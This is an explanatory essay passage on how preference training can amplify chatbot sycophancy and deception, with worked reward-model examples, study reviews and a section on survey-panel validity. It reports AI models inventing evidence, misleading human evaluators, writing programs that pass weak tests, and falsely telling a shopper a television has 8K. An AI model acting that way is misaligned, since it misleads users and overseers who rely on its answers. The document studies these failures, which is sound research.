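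A rater reads a question with two answers and chooses the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, a separate AI model that scores answers so that the scores predict which one raters will choose. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The difference between the scores is the log-odds of choosing A.

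The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Chasing the score alone could lead the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developer adds a penalty for departing from the original chatbot. Training tries to maximise

average score − *w* × (distance from the original chatbot)

The distance measures how much the answers' probabilities have changed, and *w* is the penalty weight. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/*w*). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when training makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. The same mathematics applies to deception.

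### How a small preference grows

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers about electric buses cite an invented study and the rest are honest. When raters compare a deceptive answer with an honest one, they prefer the deceptive answer 55% of the time. The reward model therefore scores it ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a deceptive answer by e^(0.20 / 0.05), or about 55. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, so the share of deceptive answers rises from 1% to about 36%.

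A weaker penalty lets the same preference have a much larger effect.

| Penalty weight | Odds of a deceptive answer multiplied by | Share of deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | 99.6% |

This example assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly, that training reaches the ideal solution, and that all deceptive answers get one score and all honest answers another. Real training uses a limited number of ratings and usually stops short of the ideal solution. A penalty weight also means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight. The 36% therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how often a real chatbot will lie.

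Raters who catch some lies may not prevent this growth. Suppose that one lie in ten is clumsy and raters choose it only 10% of the time, while they choose the other nine 55% of the time. Deceptive answers then score 0.04 points lower than honest ones on average. But with a penalty weight of 0.05, their share rises to about a third, because training removes the clumsy lies and makes the others more common. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a low average when training optimises strongly enough for the score.

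Developers can also skip this training and have the chatbot send the highest-scoring of several answers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did using predicted persuasiveness as the score. In the original bus example, the chatbot would send a deceptive answer whenever it had written at least one. With 64 answers, that would happen 47% of the time (1 − 0.99^64), however small the difference in scores.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from growing. In the bus example, subtracting 0.20 from the score of every deceptive answer would keep the share of such answers at 1%. They prove that their method gives the smallest correction that works, but do not test it in training. The method also requires a reliable way to detect the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who could identify every invented study could correct the ratings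 instead.

### Whether raters favour agreement

The best-known early evidence that raters favour agreeable answers comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The researchers described each pair of answers using 23 features and estimated how well each one predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, so a model trained on these comparisons would not simply learn to agree.

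Newer work has narrowed this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of comparisons and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs both answers were equally validating, and the difference varied between datasets. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate and therefore not sycophantic.

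Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a false answer or wrongly challenged a reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

The researchers also tested whether these scores predicted a chatbot's behaviour when it sent the highest-scoring of several answers. With more answers to choose from, the chatbot agreed with false beliefs more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. A developer who looked only at the overall rate of sycophancy could miss this, because decreases on some questions could offset increases on others.

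### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Raters may also reward false answers because they don't recognise the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this problem worse. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs, and people judged whether the results were correct.

The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could read the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

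The table shows how often people approved the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training. The two versions of the question task used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
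|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. After a model was trained with the specialised reward model, people misjudged its output 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did not put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version.

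After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The reward in the programming task gave a program full marks for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators wrote similarly simple tests, so a program that earned full marks could also pass theirs.

This result became a standard example of how ordinary training can teach models to mislead people, but the evidence for it now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the code cut them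 to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer chatbot and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer chatbot but used passages with missing text again, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in their rerun of the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the choice of chatbot or other changes may explain part of the original result.

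The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the evaluations by people. The original evaluators still approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but the criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human evaluators often can't read everything either. It seems reasonable to conclude only that, if neither the chatbot nor the source of its rewards has access to the facts, training can make false answers more convincing without making true ones more common.

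### Judging a model that is usually right

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators judged answers without knowing how reliable the model was. But professional raters may well expect a good model to be right, which can affect how they treat its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three-quarters of the questions, which covered medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban.

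In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking with the model. Half also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which ended at 73% with them and 69% without. Someone who always accepted the model's usual answer would have scored 75%.

But the arguments did help when the model's usual answer was wrong. They made people more cautious about the model's answers in general. In a typical case, the odds people gave to the model's answer rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and about fivefold if they had not. The benefit on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test. Each person also saw only one question that the model usually got wrong. In 20 of the 72 conversations where people overcame the model's usual error, the model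 had supported the right answer while talking to them.

The second study gave people more time and better pay. In it, 106 British freelancers researched 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. This guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead research in a useful direction.

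After researching GPT-4's answers, people became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms one true detail in a wrong answer may trust the rest of it more.

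But the evidence online may also have been misleading. Separating the two explanations requires a group that researches the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people did this and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else, although two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show whether the wrong answers influenced the others' research.

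### How a rater's mistakes differ from a user's

A rater may have only a few minutes for each comparison, whereas a resident deciding how to vote on the buses can take a week, ask a neighbour who drives one and look up the hospital study. A lie that half an hour of checking would expose can therefore still get a high score from a rater. Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that more time doesn't always help, but some kinds of checking can't be done in a few minutes.

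A rater also has no personal stake in the answer, so she may check the evidence less carefully, although developers can offer bonuses for accuracy. She is also less likely to enjoy a compliment, since it is addressed to somebody else. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings will favour agreement more when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken beliefs their questions contain. Some rating websites do ask users to rate answers this way, so the rater is sometimes also the user.

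Chandna and colleagues accept that commercial chatbots have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than hired raters. Results from experiments on one group may therefore not hold for the other.

Raters normally don't find out what happened after someone followed an AI's advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. They scored how well the customer's choice turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without a required feature scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

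When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but outcomes worsened, and the average outcome score became negative. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, when none did. Training on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome improved both satisfaction and outcomes. An AI model played the customers and raters during training, so this doesn't establish how human raters would have affected the chatbot. In a separate study with real people, the version trained with simulated outcomes led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

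Unlike users, who can reward whatever they like, raters follow instructions. A developer who tells raters to value accuracy may reduce the reward for flattery. If the developer instead asks which answer is more helpful, raters must decide how much a pleasant tone should count. Instructions can even reverse a result, since a rater who enjoys a flattering answer may still mark it down.

Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a person who rated the same brief greeting 10, 50 and 100. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Wu sometimes secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They missed 91% of these switches, which suggests that many of their preferences were too weak for them to remember or defend.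 It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because Wu made the switch after people had chosen.

Random mistakes make raters' preferences look weaker than they are. If a fifth of the raters in the bus example accidentally pressed the wrong button, their 55% preference for deceptive answers would appear as 53%. After training with a penalty weight of 0.05, the share of deceptive answers would reach 10% instead of 36%. The same mistakes would weaken any preference for honesty or good evidence. More raters can make the estimate more precise, but they can't remove a bias that most raters share. If tired raters tend to favour confident answers, for example, their mistakes will add up instead of cancelling out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias that comes from the rater's own state.

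### A test with blind raters

An unfinished research proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, outlines a direct test of whether raters prefer deceptive answers. Eight models would answer 1,000 questions under four instructions: to give deceptive, honest, neutral or high-effort honest answers. Raters would rank the answers without knowing which instruction had produced them.

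Experiments need a high-effort version of the honest instruction because an instruction to deceive may also make the model put more effort into its answer. To deceive someone well, a model has to predict what they will find believable, and it may add detail, sound more confident and tell a clearer story. Comparing that answer with a short honest one would be unfair, because the two would differ in effort as well as honesty. The high-effort instruction should be to write the most convincing answer that is accurate and doesn't mislead by omission.

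Suppose the comparisons gave these invented results.

| Comparison | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Deceptive beats ordinary honest | 55% |
| High-effort honest beats ordinary honest | 58% |
| Deceptive beats high-effort honest | 47% |

Raters seem to reward effort rather than deception, since they slightly prefer the honest answer when both versions are written with a lot of effort. The 55% alone would suggest that they reward deception.

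A developer should still worry about the 55%, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for the score. But the outcome also depends on which other answers the chatbot can write. If 1% of its answers before training are deceptive, 1% are high-effort honest and the rest are ordinary, training with a penalty weight of 0.05 raises the high-effort share to about 81% and the deceptive share to 7%. Without the high-effort answers, the deceptive share would reach 36%. Deception is therefore more likely to spread on questions where the chatbot can't find enough evidence to write a strong honest answer.

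The researcher would need to fact-check the answers, as in the experiments on permission to lie. The honest answer should agree with the person asking in half of the questions and disagree in the other half, to separate the effect of deception from that of agreement. The raters should have the same time limits and guidelines as the people whose ratings train commercial models. Giving a randomly chosen half of the raters more time and access to sources would show whether a preference for deceptive answers depends on failing to check them.

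The proposal plans to collect 2,700 human rankings. If each provided one independent vote between a deceptive and an honest answer, the test would have 80% power to detect a preference of about 52.7% for the deceptive answer. It would usually miss a preference of 51%, but training with a penalty weight of 0.05 on that preference could still raise the share of deceptive answers from 1% to 2.2%. A null result would not rule out a bias large enough to matter in training. The researcher could look for smaller biases by scoring all 32,000 answers with existing reward models, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement. These scores can reflect the reward models' own mistakes as well as the raters' preferences.

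## How paid online participants differ from real audiences

Many participants in the experiments so far signed up on a website such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), picked a study from a list, and took part for a small payment. A resident who hears about electric buses from a chatbot at home has not chosen to join a study and is not being paid. The differences between these two groups do not all distort results in the same direction.

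| Feature of the experiment | Probable effect on measured persuasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only some people join panels | Little change, perhaps a slight increase | Good, for ordinary survey experiments |
| Participants have taken many studies | Decrease | Moderate |
| They are paid for finishing | Decrease, through inattention | Moderate |
| They have to pay some attention | Increase | Mostly reasoning |
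| They know the persuader is an AI | Increase, compared with a hidden AI | A few experiments |
| They read a warning about deception | Decrease | Indirect |
| Nobody argues the other side | Increase | Indirect |
| They never meet the persuader again | Either | Very little |

### Who joins panels

People who answer surveys for money don't represent their country as a whole, but this distorts an average effect only if they respond differently from everyone else. Suppose a chatbot raises support for electric buses by 10 points among residents under 40 and by 8 points among older ones. The average effect would be 9.4 points in a panel where 70% of people are under 40, and 8.8 points in a town where 40% are. Although the panel is much younger than the town, it overstates the effect by only 0.6 points.

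*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) tested how much this matters using 27 experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative American samples and then repeated on MTurk with the same materials. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people through random phone numbers or addresses and gives them internet access if they lack it.

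The analysis covered 16 groups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60. Effects in the national and MTurk samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%) and were never significant in opposite directions. For each group, the researchers also calculated a slope relating the national effects to the MTurk ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01 and averaged about 0.87, so effects may be slightly larger on MTurk, although only one of the 16 confidence intervals excluded 1.

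The samples agreed mainly because different groups responded to the same message in much the same way. Within an experiment, the groups that responded most in one sample were usually not the ones that responded most in the other. Coppock and colleagues therefore suggest being more suspicious of claims that a treatment works better on one kind of person. Many secondary findings in AI persuasion research are claims of this kind, such as those about people who trust AI or know a lot about a topic. But the groups were fairly small, so the experiments could have missed moderate differences between them.

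The paper's total of 101,745 responses also overstates the amount of evidence. According to *Errata* (2026), it counts everyone in each survey wave, in some cases several times, while the analyses used 69,599 observations. None of the corrections changes an estimate.

Coppock and colleagues changed the participants but kept the messages, questions and online setting the same, so they did not test the other differences in the table. They also studied only the United States, whereas the DeepMind participants in India differed from those in Britain and America on most measures. Prior knowledge may matter more when a chatbot is lying. If confident people are better at resisting false arguments, as Jones and colleagues' results suggest, a panel of unusually well-informed people would make deception look weaker than it is.

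### Experience with many studies

Some panel members have completed many studies. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, cite research in which experienced participants showed smaller treatment effects than newcomers, so experience probably reduces measured persuasion. Someone who has already discussed three policies with three chatbots may find the fourth less impressive, and someone who has learned from a debriefing that evidence was invented may be slower to believe that a hospital study is real.

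Experience with surveys may also affect how people react to the usual method of asking for an opinion before and after the conversation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking twice did little harm, and many researchers now cite them to justify the method. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with fairly professional respondents. A newcomer might stick to her first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the persuasion, or assume the researcher expects a different answer the second time.

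### Payment for finishing

Participants paid a flat fee earn the same whether they skim or read carefully. When Mummolo and Peterson told participants nothing about an experiment's purpose, about a third later picked the right hypothesis from a list. In their first two surveys, stating the hypothesis raised that share by 10 to 22 percentage points, so roughly half of the participants who were told the answer still got it wrong minutes later.

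People who ignore a message can't be persuaded by it, so experiments like these measure the effect of giving someone a message, which is smaller than the effect of reading it. A live conversation is harder to skim because the participant has to reply, although the reply can be a single word.

Payment also attracts people who lie about where they live. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Litman found a global industry built on filling in surveys, including Facebook posts where people bought and sold MTurk worker numbers. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English. Including their answers in a persuasion study would make a message's measured effect smaller, because they could barely read it.

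### Guessing what the researcher wants

MTurk workers have a reason to please researchers, who can refuse to pay for poor work. This could create demand effects, which would usually inflate persuasion. Mummolo and Peterson tested for them in five surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated well-known political science experiments, such as one on whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party, and told a random group of participants what the researchers expected to find. The demand effect is then

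(treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people told nothing)

In one survey, researchers told some people to expect a positive effect and others a negative one, but neither group's answers shifted reliably in the expected direction. The researchers then offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a democracy and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. It had no detectable effect in the samples from a commercial survey company.

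Mummolo and Peterson also made a pessimistic estimate of how much demand effects could inflate results in ordinary experiments. The 38% of participants who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment unaided showed a treatment effect 6 points larger in the next one, though the difference was not significant. If the whole difference came from trying to help the researchers, demand would add 2.3 points (0.38 × 6) to the average effect. Mummolo and Peterson give the increase as two to three points.

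Economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds on the effect averaging 0.13 standard deviations. That would be about 3 points on the scale for the bus messages, which has a standard deviation of 25. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to address the problem.

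A three-point demand effect would not account for a 10-point change of opinion after a conversation. It could matter when comparing an honest chatbot with a deceptive one, where the whole difference may be only a few points. But it would distort that comparison only if it affected the two versions differently, and participants who talk to only one version usually don't know the other exists.

The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Sood's argument that demand effects may be rare in survey experiments only because participants aren't paying attention. A live conversation holds their attention better, so it may make demand effects more likely. Mummolo and Peterson treat the wish to look good as a separate problem and did not test it, but it could affect ratings given after an experimenter reveals a lie.

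### Forced attention

A paid participant has to stay with the chatbot long enough to finish, which removes the problem of getting attention that Simon emphasised. Outside a study, if 50 of 1,000 residents accept an invitation to chat about buses and the conversation moves their opinions by 10 points, average opinion across all 1,000 moves by half a point. Those 50 may also be unusually interested in buses and hold firmer views than most.

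Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, given that the messages cost almost nothing to write.

Forced attention also hides one way people reward a chatbot, which is by continuing to talk to it. As an invented example, suppose that in an experiment a challenging chatbot shifts listeners' views by 8 points and an agreeable one by 3. At home, perhaps a quarter of people would stay with the challenging chatbot and three-quarters with the agreeable one. If those who left were not persuaded at all, the average effects would be 2 and 2.25 points. An experiment can therefore exaggerate the influence of a chatbot that people dislike and miss much of the advantage of flattery.

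### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Participants may learn from a consent form that they will talk to an AI, or that some of what they read may be false. Whether this distorts the result depends on the audience. People who open ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI, but people who meet an automated account on a forum may not.

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against the participant's initial view. People argued less and were persuaded more when they believed they were chatting with an AI.

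In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it couldn't hold a real opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI, and that this left them more open to the opposing view. An experiment that tells participants they are talking to an AI would therefore overstate the influence of a chatbot that passes as a person.

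The explanation fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's results, in which people who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued more and changed their minds less. But neither experiment randomly assigned people to argue, so arguing may be a sign of resistance rather than a cause. The exercise question also matters much less to most people than their politics.

If people do argue less with an AI, lying should also be easier for it. For example, a resident who sees no point in arguing with a chatbot won't ask which hospital carried out the asthma study it cited, so the chatbot never has to invent an answer.

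Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek. Participants read a message against their own position on a policy. Everyone on the same side read the same text, but some believed that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive to the message in the first two experiments, more willing to share the opposing arguments and look for more information about them in the third, and less hostile to the other side in the fourth. Tormala attributes these results to a belief that AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone.

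People can be willing to listen to an argument without changing their minds. The experiment on labels described earlier found that labels had no significant effect on attitudes or willingness to share. Its result on sharing seems to conflict with that of Lu and colleagues, perhaps because they used only messages that readers opposed. Readers may dismiss an argument as partisan when it comes from a person on the other side, and an AI label would remove that objection. They have less reason to be suspicious of arguments they already accept.

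A warning about deception should have the opposite effect to an AI label. The closest evidence again comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of partisan bias. A general sentence in a consent form probably has a smaller effect than an accusation against a named company, because it is easier to overlook.

### Opposing voices and lasting relationships

In most experiments, nobody contradicts the chatbot before participants give their final answer. This probably inflates persuasion, particularly when the chatbot lies. In the COVID-19 debates, adding an opponent made people less likely to abandon a correct answer. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a quick rebuttal more than reversed the new conspiracy beliefs. Outside experiments, though, other people may also agree with the chatbot. If a resident's friends repeat the story about the hospital, she may end up believing it more firmly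 than she did right after the conversation. An experiment could test this by asking a random half of the participants to discuss the buses with someone they know before answering the final question.

The effect of having no lasting relationship with the chatbot is harder to assess. A chatbot that someone uses every day can earn more trust than a stranger, so a short experiment may underestimate that trust. But daily use also gives people more chances to catch it lying. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser's record had a clear effect only when people saw the correct answers. Whether short experiments underestimate or overestimate trust may therefore depend on whether users ever find out the truth, which is easier with a bus timetable than with a claim about asthma.

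It is also unclear how people would respond to flattery over many conversations, since they might tire of the compliments or keep coming back because of them.

### Participants who use AI to answer

Some participants now get an AI to write their answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% reported using AI for open-ended questions. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. In a Prolific pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but this does not directly measure AI use because people can paste for other reasons.

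Participants' use of AI is a bigger problem for some measurements than others. It is less likely to affect a slider rating of electric buses, because moving the slider is faster than asking an AI where to put it. But a researcher who counts how often participants argue back may be counting arguments that an AI wrote. Participants might also ask their own AI whether the hospital study exists, which would make a lie less effective in the experiment. Residents can do the same at home, so excluding participants who check wouldn't necessarily make the result more realistic.

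### Automated respondents

A program can also complete the whole survey. Westwood built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it a new demographic profile for each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so passing such a check is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human.

His experiment on demand effects matters most for persuasion research. He gave the program two of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments. In one, participants say whether the United States should attack a country that is developing nuclear weapons, and the country is described as either a democracy or a non-democracy. The program worked out the hypothesis in over 84% of trials. It supported attacking a non-democracy 57% of the time and a democracy 23% of the time, a gap of 34 percentage points. Among Mummolo and Peterson's human participants, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of 9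 points. In the other experiment, on welfare, the program exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

A program can do this, but that doesn't establish that many do, and Westwood does not claim that such programs dominate survey panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for them among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. The detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

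In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With a sample that size, it could still miss up to about 2.4% of AI agents like those tested, and it might miss more of an unfamiliar kind. Prolific funded the research and built the tool, and two of the researchers work there. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the tool.

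The flagged responses were also of poor quality, whereas the AI chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon, the lead researcher, therefore thinks that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, and that careless or dishonest people are a bigger problem than AI.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests they had validated on verified humans and three AI agents to compare seven platforms. The rate of AI-agent responses differed greatly between platforms, so researchers can't assume that a low rate on one applies to another.

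In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. The distinction is fair, and Westwood's experiments did not test the harder task. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, but according to his paper he released the analysis code and withheld only the scripts that submit answers to a survey platform. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the five people who wrote it have worked for or advised Prolific.

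Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that odd response times in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

### How much the estimate changes

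Inattentive people and crude bots have a predictable effect on an experiment. If a share *c* of respondents answers the same way whatever message they get, they contribute nothing to the difference between the groups, so

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1 / effect², so it rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *c*)². The table assumes a true effect of 10 points.

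| Share unaffected | Measured effect | Participants needed, compared with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 points | 1.02 times as many |
| 16% | 8.4 points | 1.42 times as many |
| 33% | 6.7 points | 2.23 times as many |

A researcher who knows *c* can recover the true effect by dividing the measured one by 1 − *c*. The measured difference between honest and deceptive chatbots shrinks in the same proportion, so the more persuasive chatbot should still score higher on average.

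Automated respondents that react to arguments are less predictable. If the treatment changes their answers by *a*, then

measured effect = (1 − *c*) × true effect + *c* × *a*

If 10% of the sample in the experiment on attacking a democracy behaved like Westwood's program, the measured gap would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points instead of 9. In an experiment on deception, AI respondents could instead make the measured difference too small. If people rate the deceptive bus message 4 points higher than the honest one, but the same share of AI respondents recognise the fake study and rate the deceptive message 20 points lower, the measured advantage is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 points.

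Recruiting more people doesn't remove this error, because the larger sample contains the same share of automated respondents. Researchers also can't safely guess the direction of the error. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, reading the arguments made one AI judge more accurate and another much less accurate.

### Which exclusions are safe

Researchers can safely exclude participants based on any data they collected before randomly assigning the messages, such as failed attention checks, duplicate accounts, and opinions already at the end of the scale. The remaining participants still get their version of the message by chance, so the groups stay comparable.

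Even safe exclusions can change which people a result describes. Costello and colleagues, for example, left out firm believers and firm sceptics. Westwood warns that harder tests to detect AI respondents may also screen out people who have less education or whose first language isn't English.

Excluding people for what they do after the treatment can bias the results, as with the late attention checks described earlier. Suppose residents rate two bus chatbots, one of which is deceptive. Half of the residents are trusting and would give either chatbot 70 out of 100, and half are sceptical and would give either one 40, so both chatbots average 55. The deceptive chatbot annoys the sceptics, and 60% of them start to give one-word replies. If the researcher excludes those people as inattentive, 50 trusting people and 20 sceptics remain out of every 100 residents assigned to the deceptive chatbot,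 and their average rating is (50 × 70 + 20 × 40) / 70 = 61.4. The exclusion alone makes the deceptive chatbot appear to lead by more than 6 points.

The same problem affects analyses limited to people who passed a manipulation check. *Challenging Partisan Expectations* reports one such analysis, which included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Because they identified it after the conversation, the people left in each group may no longer have been comparable. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem when they compared people who could and couldn't guess a hypothesis, because they used guesses about the previous experiment, which the next treatment could not have influenced.

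A bot check after the conversation can be safe if it depends only on something the chatbot can't change, such as whether a program is operating the browser. A check for pasted text doesn't meet this condition, since a chatbot that asks harder questions may lead more people to paste their answers.

People who quit are harder to account for, because the researcher has no final answer from them. She should at least report how many left each version, and she can calculate how much their missing answers could change the result. Suppose 5% of residents abandon the deceptive chatbot and the rest give it an average of 60 out of 100. The average for everyone assigned to it would then be between 57 (0.95 × 60), if all the quitters would have given it 0, and 62 (57 + 0.05 × 100), if they would all have given it 100. If nobody quits the honest chatbot and it averages 55, the deceptive one scores higher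 even in the worst case. If nobody quits the honest one and it averages 59, the missing answers could reverse the result.

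## Tests with real money, real forums and real elections

Careful screening can make a panel's answers more trustworthy, but moving a slider is still different from voting or donating. To make their tests more realistic, some researchers have offered people money they could keep, asked about candidates in a current election, or approached people who didn't know they were in a study.

### Donations to Save the Children

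Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how much money an AI and professional canvassers could raise. The 2,888 participants came from Prolific, and each could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK, or to an AI about a neutral topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

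The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, because their firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. They earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as in the policy conversations. Claude was instructed to explain concretely what a single donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely (11.3 to 18.1).

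Claude persuaded a larger share of people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The difference in average donation is weaker evidence, because Claude and the canvassers may have persuaded different kinds of people to donate.

These participants lost real money by agreeing, but their situation differed from that of people canvassed in the street. They had chosen to take part, were earning about £12 an hour, and typically spent ten minutes in the conversation, whereas a passer-by can keep walking. The money they gave up was a small bonus they had only just received, while AppcoUK's past campaigns for the charity had raised an average of about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces, which may be a large part of their skill.

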